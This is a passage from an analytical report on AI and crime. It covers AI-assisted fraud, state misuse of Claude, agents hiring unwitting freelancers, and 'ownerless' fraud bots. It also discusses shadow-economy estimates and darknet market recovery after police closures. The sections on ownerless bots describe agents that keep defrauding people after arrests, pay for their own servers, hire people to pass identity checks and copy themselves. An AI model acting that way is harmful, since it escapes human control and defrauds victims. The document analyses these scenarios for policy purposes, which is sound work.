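How much AI adds to scam income in general is harder to establish. Comparing gangs that buy AI tools with gangs that do not could mislead, because the buyers may have been larger and more skilful to begin with. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they adopted AI, or compare gangs of similar size that run the same kind of scam. Even then, income per gang might have risen because the most successful gangs took victims from the rest, not because fraud as a whole had grown.

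#### Crime on behalf of states

Several well-known cases involve states and provide little evidence of what ordinary criminals can earn. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The campaign shows what an agent can do for a capable attacker, but these attackers wanted information and did not have to make a profit.

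North Korea's remote workers are harder to classify because they commit fraud for money but have a government's support. Anthropic describes operatives who use Claude to get and keep programming jobs at technology companies under false pretences, and whose salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. Without a government's support, an ordinary gang would have to find its own recruits and protect them from the police.

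Europol warns that governments hostile to the EU pay gangs for cyberattacks and sabotage, partly so that they can deny involvement. A state could similarly sign an AI agreement that limits delegation and have a gang do the prohibited work.

### Forecasts of crime run by AI

Europol wrote in its 2025 assessment that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". This is a prediction, and Europol cites no existing network of this kind. News coverage gave the warning considerable weight because it came from Europol, which compiles the assessment every four years from the data of police forces across the EU (Fortune, 2025). Those data, however, concern crimes that people have already committed.

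A year later, Europol still described the use of AI agents as "a developing driver for crime". It expects fraud to become a far greater threat once criminals use such systems to automate more of their work. An agent had already done much of the work in Anthropic's extortion case in the summer of 2025, but a few early cases can appear well before police forces see enough of them to call the practice common. A person also chose the goal in that case, gave the agent written instructions and expected to collect the money, so the agent was still some way from controlling a network.

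Europol wants police forces to adopt AI quickly, to close what it calls a "velocity gap" between them and criminals. A limit on delegation could widen this gap if it applied to police and banks. Fraudsters would keep using voice bots, while a bank might have to employ people to check payments that software now checks in a fraction of a second. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to exempt fraud detection, even though every exemption makes a limit harder to verify.

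### An agent that hires people

An AI agent could commit physical crimes without robots by hiring people through freelance platforms, a possibility Krook (2026) considers in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. An agent with a means of payment could divide a crime into small jobs that each look innocent, so that none of the people hired knows the whole plan, as in some heist films. Krook quotes an agent's request on RentAHuman for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. That errand was presumably harmless, but a person who accepts such a job cannot easily find out what it is for.

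Krook argues that if an agent organised a crime in this way, a court might find nobody guilty. He mainly analyses English law, under which most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent. In one example, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers to register a company and organise meetings. The freelancers may not know that the scheme is illegal, the user never wanted a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent made the plan, but the law does not treat software as a person who can have a guilty mind.

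Courts have long treated a person who unknowingly helps to commit a crime as an "innocent agent" and placed the guilt on whoever used them. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. When an AI agent plans the crime, the same reasoning places the guilt on software, which no court can convict.

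Krook examines five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired people. Of the 20 possible defendants, one is clearly liable, ten might be, depending on what they knew or intended, and nine are not. This count overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine are the agent, counted once in each scenario, and an agent cannot be liable under present law.

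A user who deliberately orders a crime is the only clearly liable defendant, and members of a criminal organisation normally do this. Using an agent does not remove their intent. Hired people who suspect a crime and avoid asking questions may also be guilty. With an organised gang, the main difficulty is therefore likely to be finding the user. The hired people may be the only ones the police can identify, and Krook worries that this will give the police a strong incentive to hold the hired people responsible.

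Liability is harder to establish when a gang orders one crime and the agent commits another. Krook suggests that a user who foresaw that the agent might commit a more serious crime of the same kind would be liable for it, and cites a 1985 judgment, Chan Wing-Siu. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in R v Jogee (2016), and foresight now counts only as evidence of intent. A gang leader might therefore escape liability more easily than Krook suggests.

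Krook cites no real case in which an agent hired people to take part in a crime without their knowing it. The closest court case he discusses is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. A chatbot encouraged him, but the plan was his own and the chatbot hired nobody. Human gangs already use the method. Europol reports that they recruit young people online who often know little about the wider network and can reveal little if caught. If an AI agent planned the crime, the police could not arrest the planner.

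Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and hired people when the risks of using agents are common knowledge. He compares a user who releases an agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable for the harm it does after it escapes. Strict liability would help in the pyramid scheme, where the user is known, but not if nobody could find the user.

### When a gang's tool becomes ownerless

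A fraud bot remains a gang's tool as long as a member holds its keys or can change its instructions. If the police do not know who that member is, the bot has a hidden owner. The agent in Anthropic's extortion case was far from ownerless, because it followed one person's instructions and ran on accounts that Anthropic could close.

A gang has little reason to give up control of a bot that makes money, so a bot would probably become ownerless by accident. Suppose the police arrest every member of a gang but do not find the server that runs its bot. If the bot pays for the server from its own wallet, it may go on defrauding people after the trial. A convicted member who has memorised the wallet's key still owns the bot and could collect the money after leaving prison. The bot is ownerless if the key exists only in a secure enclave and nobody can change the bot's instructions.

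How the gang arranged its wallets would greatly affect what investigators could achieve by emptying them. If all the bot's copies draw on one wallet, anyone who obtains its key can stop them by emptying it. Qu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the copies share only their surplus. In that case, the copies could keep sending money to a wallet that nobody uses after the arrests. Emptying that wallet would recover some of the victims' money, but the copies would continue to run.

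An ownerless fraud bot would also have less need to launder money than the gang that built it. The gang wanted to buy cars and houses, which required money that appeared to come from a legal source. The bot needs to buy only computing, and some suppliers accept cryptocurrency without asking where it came from. However, a stablecoin issuer could still freeze the bot's money.

Identity checks might stop such a bot from renting a new server, but it could try to hire somebody to pass them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which adapts Krook's idea, describes an agent that has a fictitious owner and gets its identity documents by paying people to complete biometric checks. The police could trace the face or fingerprint in the register to a real person, but that person might remember only a short, well-paid job.

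## How large illicit and shadow economies are

Nobody has yet had the chance to evade a limit on delegation, so there is no record of how many people would. The nearest comparison is with rules that people already evade. Economists and police agencies have tried for decades to measure undeclared work, illegal trade and the proceeds of crime. Their estimates range from less than 1 per cent of a country's output to more than 60 per cent, partly because they measure different things.

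### What the totals count

The shadow economy consists mostly of legal work that people hide, such as a builder's cash jobs or a restaurant's undeclared takings. *Shadow Economies Around the World* (Medina and Schneider, 2018) defines it as all economic activity hidden from the authorities for monetary, regulatory or institutional reasons, such as to avoid taxes or paperwork, or because the rule of law is weak. Medina and Schneider try to leave out crime and unpaid work at home. The illicit economy consists of trade in things the law forbids, such as heroin, together with the proceeds of crimes such as fraud.

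Feige (2016), in *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, sorts hidden economies by the rules people break. Tax evasion creates an unreported economy, breaches of labour law create an informal one, and trade in prohibited goods creates an illegal one. He argues that there are as many hidden economies as there are sets of rules to break. A limit on delegation to AI agents would therefore create a new one. A publisher that secretly let an agent write its newsletter might still pay all its taxes, and no existing estimate of the shadow economy would include this activity.

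Some totals measure value added and others measure gross flows. Suppose a cannabis grower sells a crop to a dealer for $1,000, and the dealer sells it to smokers for $3,000. Gross flows are the total payments, or $4,000. Value added is what each seller receives minus what the seller paid for supplies, so it comes to about $3,000 if the grower's supplies cost almost nothing. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, is the sum of value added. Moving money between wallets increases gross flows and x402 volume, but not value added.

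International accounting rules count illegal activity in GDP only if it supplies goods or services for which there is a market. Drug dealing therefore counts, but fraud does not, because a fraudster who takes $3,000 from a pensioner has produced nothing. Since AI helps fraudsters more than it helps drug dealers, a measure based on GDP would leave out much of its effect on crime.

Illegal production looks small in the official accounts that include it. According to Feige, it adds 0.1 per cent to GDP in Germany, about 0.7 per cent in Britain and Poland, and 1 per cent in Italy. The United States leaves illegal production out of its accounts, partly because it has no data.

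### Measuring hidden legal work

The most direct way to measure a shadow economy is to ask people about it. In 2015 the Lithuanian Free Market Institute and its partners surveyed 6,000 people in six countries. Medina and Schneider report that undeclared hours came to 4.2 per cent of normal working hours in Sweden and 20.7 per cent in Poland. Other researchers ask company managers how much firms like theirs underreport income and wages. This method put the Latvian shadow economy at an average of 27.8 per cent of GDP between 2009 and 2015. Both methods rely on respondents to report undeclared activity honestly.

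Tax authorities can estimate evasion by auditing returns instead of asking people about it. The American tax service used to examine samples of 45,000 to 50,000 returns in great detail, in what Feige calls "audits from hell", until political opposition ended the programme. It later used less intrusive audits to estimate that taxpayers had failed to pay $450 billion on time in 2006, and that it would never collect $385 billion of this.

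Statistical offices correct sources that they know to be incomplete, work out the most that could be missing from each industry, and commission special surveys where they know little. For 2011 and 2012, their adjustments ranged from 1 per cent of GDP in Norway to 17.5 per cent in Italy. According to the journal article *Measuring the unobservable*, such figures are the best source on the size of the informal economy, because statistical offices can use confidential records that outside scholars can't.

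#### Currency demand

The economist Phillip Cagan noticed that Americans held more cash during the Second World War than he could explain, and concluded that they were hiding income from the tax authorities. He estimated unreported income in 1945 at 9 to 10 per cent of GDP. A later version of his method, which Vito Tanzi developed, has four steps:

1. The researcher collects figures on how much cash a country's people held over many years.
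2. A statistical model estimates how cash holdings change with ordinary factors, such as income and interest rates, and with reasons to hide income, such as taxes and regulation.
3. The researcher calculates how much cash people would have held without those reasons to hide income, and subtracts it from what they actually held.
4. The researcher multiplies this excess cash by the amount of income that each unit of cash supports in a year.

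Suppose the excess cash is $10 billion. If each dollar supports $6 of income a year, the shadow economy is worth $60 billion, but if cash circulates faster there and each dollar supports $9, it is worth $90 billion. Researchers usually assume that cash circulates at the same speed in the official and shadow economies, an assumption Medina and Schneider call arbitrary. The method also misses hidden deals settled without cash. It would therefore miss nearly everything an ownerless agent did, because software doesn't use banknotes.

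### The MIMIC model

Most of the widely quoted worldwide figures come from a model called MIMIC, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the shadow economy as a quantity that nobody can observe, and infers it from its supposed causes and symptoms. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

*η* = *γ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ζ*

*y*<sub>j</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub>*η* + *ε*<sub>j</sub>

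Here *η* is the shadow economy. Each *x* is a cause, such as the tax burden, regulation or unemployment, and each *y* is a symptom, such as the amount of cash in circulation or the official employment rate. The weights *γ* and *λ* express how strongly each cause and symptom is linked to the shadow economy, and *ζ* and *ε* are error terms. The researcher looks for the weights that best reproduce how the observed causes and symptoms vary together.

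Because nobody has observed *η*, it has no unit. The researcher supplies one by fixing the weight of one symptom in advance, usually at 1 or −1. The model then produces an index, and the researcher converts it into a share of GDP with a figure for one year from another method, usually currency demand:

size in year *t* = (index in year *t* ÷ index in 2000) × size in 2000.

The MIMIC index shows how the shadow economy changes over time, but its size as a share of GDP depends on an outside estimate. If that estimate is 20 per cent for 2000 and the index then rises from 100 to 110, the shadow economy has grown to 22 per cent of GDP. If the outside estimate is 10 per cent, the same rise gives 11 per cent.

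Medina and Schneider used this model to estimate that the shadow economy averaged 31.9 per cent of GDP across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015. Their country averages range from 7.2 per cent in Switzerland to 62.3 per cent in Bolivia. The overall figure appears to count every country equally, so it should not be read as a share of world output, most of which comes from large economies with smaller shadow sectors. In *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy* (2020), Medina and Schneider extended the estimates to 2017 for 157 countries. They tested the model with satellite data on night-time light and found its results similar to figures from 23 statistical offices.

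Even the 2018 paper suggests that the main figure is too high. High taxes also encourage people to repair their own roofs or ask a neighbour for help, and the model cannot separate this from paid work. It also counts legally bought materials. When Medina and Schneider removed such items and smuggling from the estimates for Estonia and Germany, about 65 per cent remained. They applied a similar correction to 31 European countries for 2017, and the average fell from 17.1 to 11.1 per cent of GDP. If the same correction held worldwide, the 31.9 per cent would fall to about 21 per cent.

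#### The dispute over calibration

*Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models* (Breusch, 2005) examined three applications of the method and concluded that it was "unfit for the purpose". One objection is that changing the weight the researcher fixes in advance from 1 to −1 reverses the signs of all the causes' weights, so a tax rise that seemed to enlarge the shadow economy now seems to shrink it. *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models* (Dell'Anno and Schneider, 2006) defended one of the three applications, arguing, as quoted by Feige, that the opposite sign would contradict well-known theories and evidence. But if a researcher chooses the sign because it fits the theory, the result cannot also count as evidence for the theory. Feige adds that some standard models of tax evasion predict the opposite effect.

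Feige found that a 2010 paper by Schneider, Buehn and Montenegro reversed its results between versions. The original version reported that the shadow economy grew between 1999 and 2007 in virtually all of 162 countries. The revised version used the same estimated weights but reported that it shrank in virtually all of them. Schneider and his co-authors attributed the reversal to a "calibration error (sign switch)".

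Feige also compared Schneider's figures with those of statistical offices. Schneider's were on average two and a half times as large in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, and eight times as large in a group of mostly rich countries. They should have been smaller, because the official figures include illegal and informal production and Schneider's definition does not. For Sweden, Schneider's estimate was 19.2 per cent of GDP and the statistical office's was 1.3 per cent. The two were much closer for Moldova, at 47.3 and 33.5 per cent.

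Schneider (2016), in *Comment on Feige's Paper*, replied that his data were properly documented and that the same criticisms applied to Feige's own results. He proposed that they write a joint paper on the strengths and weaknesses of each method. The official figures also have problems, because they include only what each office managed to measure. Feige notes that in several countries, estimates based on production were about twice as high as those based on spending.

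Feige is nevertheless right about the worldwide averages, which depend too heavily on the outside figure to count as measurements. Medina and Schneider themselves discuss a newer hybrid method that gives considerably lower values for most countries. Currency demand accounts for more than 97 per cent of the variation in that method's results, and MIMIC accounts for the rest.

Negotiators of an AI agreement also cannot use MIMIC estimates to predict how much evasion would increase if a limit on delegation became stricter. They might look at how shadow economies respond to higher taxes, but Medina and Schneider acknowledge that the model calculates the shadow economy partly from tax data, so a link between the two appears automatically.

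### The proceeds of crime

Estimates of drug markets often start from seizures or surveys. If police seize 10 tonnes of cocaine and believe they catch a tenth of the supply, they would estimate the supply at 100 tonnes. If they catch only a twentieth, the supply is 200 tonnes, and they can't tell from seizure records which share is right. Surveys ask people how often they use drugs and how much they spend, but many users lie, and the heaviest users are the hardest to reach.

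In the best-known worldwide estimate, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that criminals took in about $2.1 trillion in 2009, excluding tax evasion. That was 3.6 per cent of world GDP, within a range of 2.3 to 5.5 per cent. According to UNODC's *Illicit money* (2011), criminals may have laundered about $1.6 trillion of this. Typical transnational organised crime, such as drug trafficking, counterfeiting and human trafficking, made up a smaller part. Drug Policy Facts' *Annual Proceeds of Transnational Organized Crime* quotes UNODC's estimate of about 1.5 per cent of GDP, roughly half of it from drugs.

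UNODC found its result consistent with an older range from the International Monetary Fund, which put money laundering at 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP. This is weak confirmation, because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) calls the range perhaps the most widely quoted figure on the subject and dates it to 1998. The economist Peter Reuter has long criticised crime figures of this kind, which are repeated from one report to the next without anyone checking their basis. UNODC urged caution about its own total and called for more systematic data.

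Applying the 3.6 per cent estimate to today's GDP assumes that crime has grown exactly as fast as the economy for seventeen years, although cryptocurrency crime barely existed in 2009. The estimate also cannot be added to the size of the shadow economy, because it combines income from selling drugs with income from theft, which involves no sale.

Low confiscation rates do not help check estimates of total illicit flows, because they are calculated from those estimates. UNODC estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of illicit financial flows, which is the amount seized or frozen divided by the estimated total. If that estimate is double the true total, the calculated rate is half the true rate.

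### Tracing payments on blockchains

Cryptocurrency seems to offer better data, since most blockchains are public. A tracing company first labels certain addresses as illicit, for instance because a government has sanctioned their owner or a fraud victim has paid money into them. It then looks for other addresses that seem to belong to the same owner and adds up everything all these addresses received during the year.

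Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) explains that its totals for illicit crypto payments are lower bounds, because the company keeps discovering addresses and adding their past payments. Chainalysis first estimated the 2023 total at $24.2 billion and raised it to $46.1 billion a year later. It later raised its 2024 total from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. Comparing a new total with the first estimate for the previous year therefore exaggerates growth, while comparing it with the revised estimate may understate growth.

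Chainalysis reported at least $154 billion in crypto crime for 2025, an increase of 162 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). Most of the increase had little to do with ordinary criminals. Entities under sanctions received $104 billion, nearly eight times as much as the year before, according to Asia Times. Without them, the total rose from about $44 billion to $50 billion, a little over a tenth.

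A rival company, TRM Labs, arrived at a similar total of $158 billion. In its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), a single token linked to Russia, A7A5, accounts for $72 billion, and a related group of wallets for another $39 billion. TRM Labs attributes part of the rise to new sanctions and to its own progress in identifying addresses. When a government sanctions a large exchange, analysts start counting payments they would previously have ignored as illicit, even if the customers behave as they did before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM Labs has had to revise its figures too, raising its total for 2023 from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion.

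These are gross flows, and a company's purchase of machine parts through a sanctioned exchange counts as much as a theft of the same sum. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) gives another Chainalysis figure for 2025, more than $82 billion in laundered cryptocurrency. The two totals may well overlap, so they should not be added together. Transparency International U.S. (2026) describes private estimates like these as "directional rather than definitive", and notes TRM Labs' finding that illicit activity fell as a share of all cryptocurrency transactions in 2025. The dollar value of illicit activity rose, but legitimate use grew faster.

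### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Some of the AI activity that might escape an agreement would not appear in any of these methods' totals.

| Type of estimate | Publisher that delegates secretly but pays its taxes | Ownerless newsletter agent | Fraud bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow economy | Not included | Included in principle, but leaves no trace in cash | Not included, because theft is not production |
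| Criminal proceeds | Not included | Not included if it only evades tax | Included |
| Blockchain tracing | Not included | Included only if somebody labels its wallet illicit | Included once somebody links its wallet to the fraud |

The secretive publisher has the most in common with today's shadow economy. Much hidden work takes place inside registered firms, which have addresses and something to lose, so researchers can ask their managers about unreported wages. Medina and Schneider assume that people weigh the taxes and labour costs they would avoid against the chance of being caught and the likely fine. A publisher deciding whether to replace its editors with a model would make much the same calculation. If people evade an AI agreement as they evade taxes, much of the evasion will probably come from citizens and companies of the countries that signed it.

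American tax audits suggest that leak would be smallest where someone else has to report the activity. Feige reports that people comply best with tax law on income with the strictest reporting rules. An employer reports wages, for example, but nobody but the builder reports a builder's cash jobs. Similarly, secret delegation would be much harder to hide if a company's model supplier had to report what the company bought than if the company ran a downloadable model on its own machines.

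Most people in the shadow economy live near their customers. A hairdresser in Bolivia cannot cut hair in Zurich, so Bolivia's large shadow economy does little harm to taxpaying hairdressers there. But an ownerless agent on a server in a country that ignores the agreement can sell newsletters everywhere. The average size of shadow economies is therefore a poor guide to how much ownerless agents could sell, because a few countries with weak enforcement could supply customers in all the others.

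People can also work only a limited number of hours. In the 2015 survey, Poles who had done undeclared work spent an average of 25.5 hours a week on it. A builder who wanted to do a hundred times as much work would have to hire people, whereas an AI agent could copy itself if it had enough machines and electricity.

Economists have also used electricity consumption to estimate the size of shadow economies. Kaufmann and Kaliberda assumed that a country's electricity use grows about as fast as its whole economy, so if electricity use grows faster than official GDP, the difference is growth in hidden activity. The method works badly for services that need little power, and it would not work much better for agents. Suppose customers in one market buy a million small writing jobs a month, and ownerless agents do a quarter of them. At the pace of the one-processor agent in the earlier example,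 with customers accepting 40 per cent of the work, this would take about 2,600 H100 processors. Each can draw up to 700 watts, so together they would use less than 2 megawatts, too little to notice in national electricity statistics. A hosting company that rented out all of these processors would know it had, although it might not know what they were for.

### When outsiders undercut firms that comply

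Suppose an agreement reserves these writing jobs for people, and firms that comply charge $40 a job. They spend $24 of this on writers' pay and other costs that fall when they do fewer jobs. Another $12 covers offices, equipment and other fixed costs, leaving a profit of $4. The numbers are invented.

Outsiders can hurt the firms by taking customers or by forcing them to lower their price. Let *s* be the share of customers that the firms lose, and *d* the price cut, in dollars, that they need to keep the rest. The firms cover their fixed costs as long as

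(1 − *s*)(16 − *d*) ≥ 12.

| Price cut forced on the firms | Largest share of customers they can lose |
|---|---|
| $0 | 25% |
| $1 | 20% |
| $2 | 14% |
| $3 | 8% |
| $4 | 0% |

If the outsiders resemble undeclared builders, they soon have all the work they can handle. The firms can go on charging everybody else $40, so the outsiders' lower costs mostly increase their own earnings. The firms survive unless they lose more than a quarter of their customers, so the dispute over MIMIC matters a great deal in this case. They would close if outsiders took 31.9 per cent of the market, the shadow economy's uncorrected average, but would survive with a small profit at the corrected 21 per cent.

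If the outsiders can copy themselves to meet any demand, the firms have to match their price. Customers may pay extra for a supplier they can sue, but once the firms have to cut their price by more than $4, or 10 per cent, they lose money even if they keep every customer. The ownerless agent in the earlier example could do a $40 job for $28, after allowing for lost copies and customers' distrust. That is $12 less, three times the cut the firms can bear. The outsiders' market share would then understate the threat to the firms, because it could still be tiny when the firms had to start cutting prices.

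The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since firms can move to cheaper offices and some customers would never buy from an unknown supplier. It also assumes agents can obtain as many processors as they want. With only 500, they could complete about 48,000 of the million jobs a month, however low their costs. The firms would lose roughly 5 per cent of their customers and could still charge the rest $40, and their profit would fall by about a fifth.

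## What police closures do to darknet markets

How much outsiders can sell also depends on how quickly they recover when police shut down their marketplaces. The longest record of such recoveries comes from darknet markets, websites where anonymous sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. Police have been closing them since 2013. Most display customer reviews and take payment in Bitcoin, so researchers can estimate sales before and after a closure.

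### How a darknet market works

*Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes the business of darknet market operators as managing other people's risks. The operators usually sell nothing themselves. The site runs on Tor, a network that hides the visitor's and the server's internet addresses from each other by relaying traffic through several computers. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, which the market holds in escrow. The seller sends the goods after the market confirms the payment, but receives the money only when the buyer reports that the goods have arrived. The buyer then leaves a rating, which helps later buyers choose a seller.

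Escrow protects buyers and sellers from each other but not from the operators, who can close the site and keep all the money they hold. Users call this an exit scam. The operators of Evolution, then the largest market, did it in March 2015. One remedy is a Bitcoin payment that any two of the buyer, the seller and the operator can release, so the buyer and seller can still release the money if the market disappears. Evolution claimed to offer this, but its version did not work as intended and hardly anyone used it.

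After police seize a darknet market, somebody can quickly put up a similar website. Police closed Silk Road, the first successful market, in October 2013, and its former administrators and sellers had Silk Road 2.0 online about a month later. It is harder to replace the ratings, which disappear with the site, and to attract enough buyers and sellers at the same time. Soska and Christin found that new markets either grew fast or never took off.

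Sellers can save part of their reputation by using the same PGP key on a new site. Nobody else can forge the key's signature, so old customers can check that they are dealing with the same person. A seller with a PGP key therefore loses her whole reputation only if she no longer dares to use her old identity. Many sellers also keep accounts on several markets in case one closes. Soska and Christin traced 29,258 seller accounts to 9,386 sellers, or about three accounts each.

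### How long sales take to recover

Soska and Christin repeatedly copied the pages of 35 markets, mostly between 2013 and 2015. They estimated sales on 16 of them by matching each review with the item's price, leaving out some absurdly high prices that sellers post to discourage orders when they are out of stock. In 2013, before police closed it, Silk Road was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day. A rival, Black Market Reloaded, soon made up much of the loss. That market and Sheep Marketplace, which had also taken in Silk Road's trade, closed before the end of the year, Sheep apparently in an exit scam. Even so, total sales by late January 2014 were far higher than before Silk Road's closure.

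In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and a number of smaller sites in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets for 62 weeks, including three that the police closed. The weekly number of reviews fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets the police had left alone, and then rose to about twice its earlier level. Prices hardly changed. The doubling is only a rough estimate, because the markets had already been growing before the operation and the data came from irregular and incomplete copies of the sites.

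*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) found a much faster recovery. The study examined 133 million Bitcoin transactions connected with 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. Of the 24 closures in this period, 12 were exit scams, nine were police raids and three were voluntary. Total sales recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days.

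The recovery times of nine days and nine weeks conflict less than they seem to. Onymous removed several markets at once, whereas a typical closure removes one. ElBahrawy and colleagues also detected recoveries by comparing a short-term average of sales with a longer-term one, which can register an upturn before sales have fully recovered.

One closure makes little difference to a year's trade. If it halves total sales and they then recover at a steady pace, the lost sales equal a quarter of normal sales over the recovery period. At $300,000 a day, that is about $675,000 if recovery takes nine days and $4.7 million if it takes nine weeks, out of roughly $110 million a year. To keep sales a quarter below normal all year, the police would have to repeat an operation on the scale of Onymous every nine weeks, with the same effect each time.

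### Sellers who leave and markets that grow

Sales can recover even if many sellers do not return. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found 6 per cent on the two surviving markets four weeks after Onymous and 8 per cent after twelve weeks. Among dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, 75 per cent were still active after four weeks and 81 per cent after twelve.

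*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which covered 39 markets, found that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous, a police operation involving 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution closed following a theft by its operators. Evolution's size partly explains why the second drop was larger.

Some of the missing dealers had probably changed their names. ElBahrawy and colleagues tracked users by Bitcoin wallet rather than by name and found that most regular users kept trading. Five days after a typical closure, the number of returning users on other markets was 85 per cent of the number expected without the closure. Their data include buyers as well as sellers, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a dealer who changed her name and kept her wallet would count as missing in one study and active in the other.

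The median user who moved to another market had traded about $3,900, ten times as much as the median user who did not, so a closure can remove many users without removing much trade.

Criminologists call it displacement when police action leads offenders to move to another place or service. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same market, usually the one with the highest sales. That market's share of all trade roughly doubled within six days, to 27 per cent. After Onymous, Evolution's share of the reviews in Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's data rose to about 72 per cent, which probably made its exit scam a few months later more profitable. When most people move to the same market, the police can also guess where they will go.

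### The Hansa operation

In the summer of 2017, Dutch police secretly ran the market Hansa for 27 days to trap users who moved there after another market closed. A tip had led them to Hansa's servers, and German police had arrested its administrators. The Dutch police turned off the encryption of private messages so they could read the street addresses that buyers sent to sellers. In early July the FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest market, without saying so, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa. On 20 July the police closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

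*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied what the sellers did next by examining all 220 who joined the forum of Dream Market, the largest surviving market, in July and August. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay alone, 8 per cent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2 per cent on Hansa alone. The remaining 40 per cent had no traceable history. (These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 40 per cent for AlphaBay, which does not fit its count of 131 sellers with a known past.)

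Sellers without a history became more common after 20 July, while the number arriving from Hansa stopped growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that many established sellers were alarmed enough to give up their names and ratings and start again. Even among the 131 sellers with a known past, a third had changed their username, their PGP key or both.

This evidence is only suggestive. Some of the unknown sellers were probably beginners. Van Wegberg and Verburgh also say that Hansa had only a marginal share of the trade, so few sellers could have come from there. Chua (2021) provides some support, having measured a fall in trust among Dream Market's users after the police impersonation but not after the conventional takedown of AlphaBay. Reddit users were already worried about Dream Market the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Dream Market still online?*. Dream Market's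 forum still grew from about 10,000 users to almost 20,000 in the first nine months of 2017.

The Hansa operation may have affected sellers more than an ordinary seizure would, because police who have read a seller's messages can make her established name too dangerous to use even if its reviews survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns $5,000 a month under her established name. Under a new name she would earn $1,000 in the first month and $1,000 more each month until she was back at $5,000, so starting again would cost her $10,000. If the police have been reading her messages, keeping the old name might raise her risk of prison by 10 percentage points. She should then start again if avoiding prison is worth more than $100,000 to her, as it probably is. If keeping the name after an ordinary seizure raises the risk by only 1 point, avoiding prison would have to be worth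 more than $1 million to her to justify starting again.

### Closures since 2022

These studies end before April 2022, when German police seized the servers of Hydra, a Russian-language market. (Operation Onymous had closed an unrelated English-language market of the same name.) In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, only AlphaBay had more users and sales than the Russian-language Hydra. The recovery times they found may not apply to Hydra, because its customers needed another market in Russian and the data include only one other.

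Police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. Help Net Security's *Police shut down long-running dark web drug market* (2025) reports that they arrested its administrator in Barcelona and took action against a moderator and six of its biggest sellers. Archetyp had handled at least €250 million in just over five years, or very roughly €140,000 a day. According to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*, sellers moved to the markets Abacus and TorZon within hours and used PGP-signed messages to transfer their reputations. Abacus went offline a few weeks later, apparently in an exit scam.

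Police arrested the administrator of Crimenetwork, a German-language market, in December 2024, but a new operator allegedly rebuilt it within days. By the time police closed it again in May 2026, it had more than 22,000 users and had earned its operator over €3.6 million in commissions and fees, according to Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* (2026). The authorities secured only about €194,000 in assets, but they also obtained data on users and transactions, which may be more valuable than the money.

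Police used such data in Operation TorNado, which Europol announced in November 2026. Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026) reports that investigators pursued people who had traded on five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp. There was about one arrest for every 1,700 Archetyp users, so the average user faced little risk. But El Cronista's *Dark web crackdown* reports total seizures of 5.7 tonnes of drugs and more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, far more than police took when they closed Archetyp and Crimenetwork. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni had recommended concentrating on important sellers, because a few sellers account for much of the trade.

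In a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *Global police crackdown on dark web nets 350 arrests*, Europol acknowledged that dark web markets "continue to adapt despite takedowns".

### Guarantee markets on Telegram

Much larger sums pass through guarantee markets, which provide escrow for Chinese-speaking fraudsters on the messaging service Telegram. Sellers offer money laundering, stolen identity documents, fake investment websites, and AI tools for imitating faces and voices. Because these markets run on Telegram rather than Tor, Telegram can close their channels. This makes Telegram a choke point, a service that many actors need and few providers supply.

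Telegram used this power in May 2025 against the largest of them, Huione Guarantee, which had handled more than $27 billion. Huione had already bought 30 per cent of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, the previous December, and it now directed its sellers there. Lawfare reports that Huione had also launched a stablecoin that it claimed nobody could freeze. RUSI, a British security think tank, describes the closure as closer to a rebranding.

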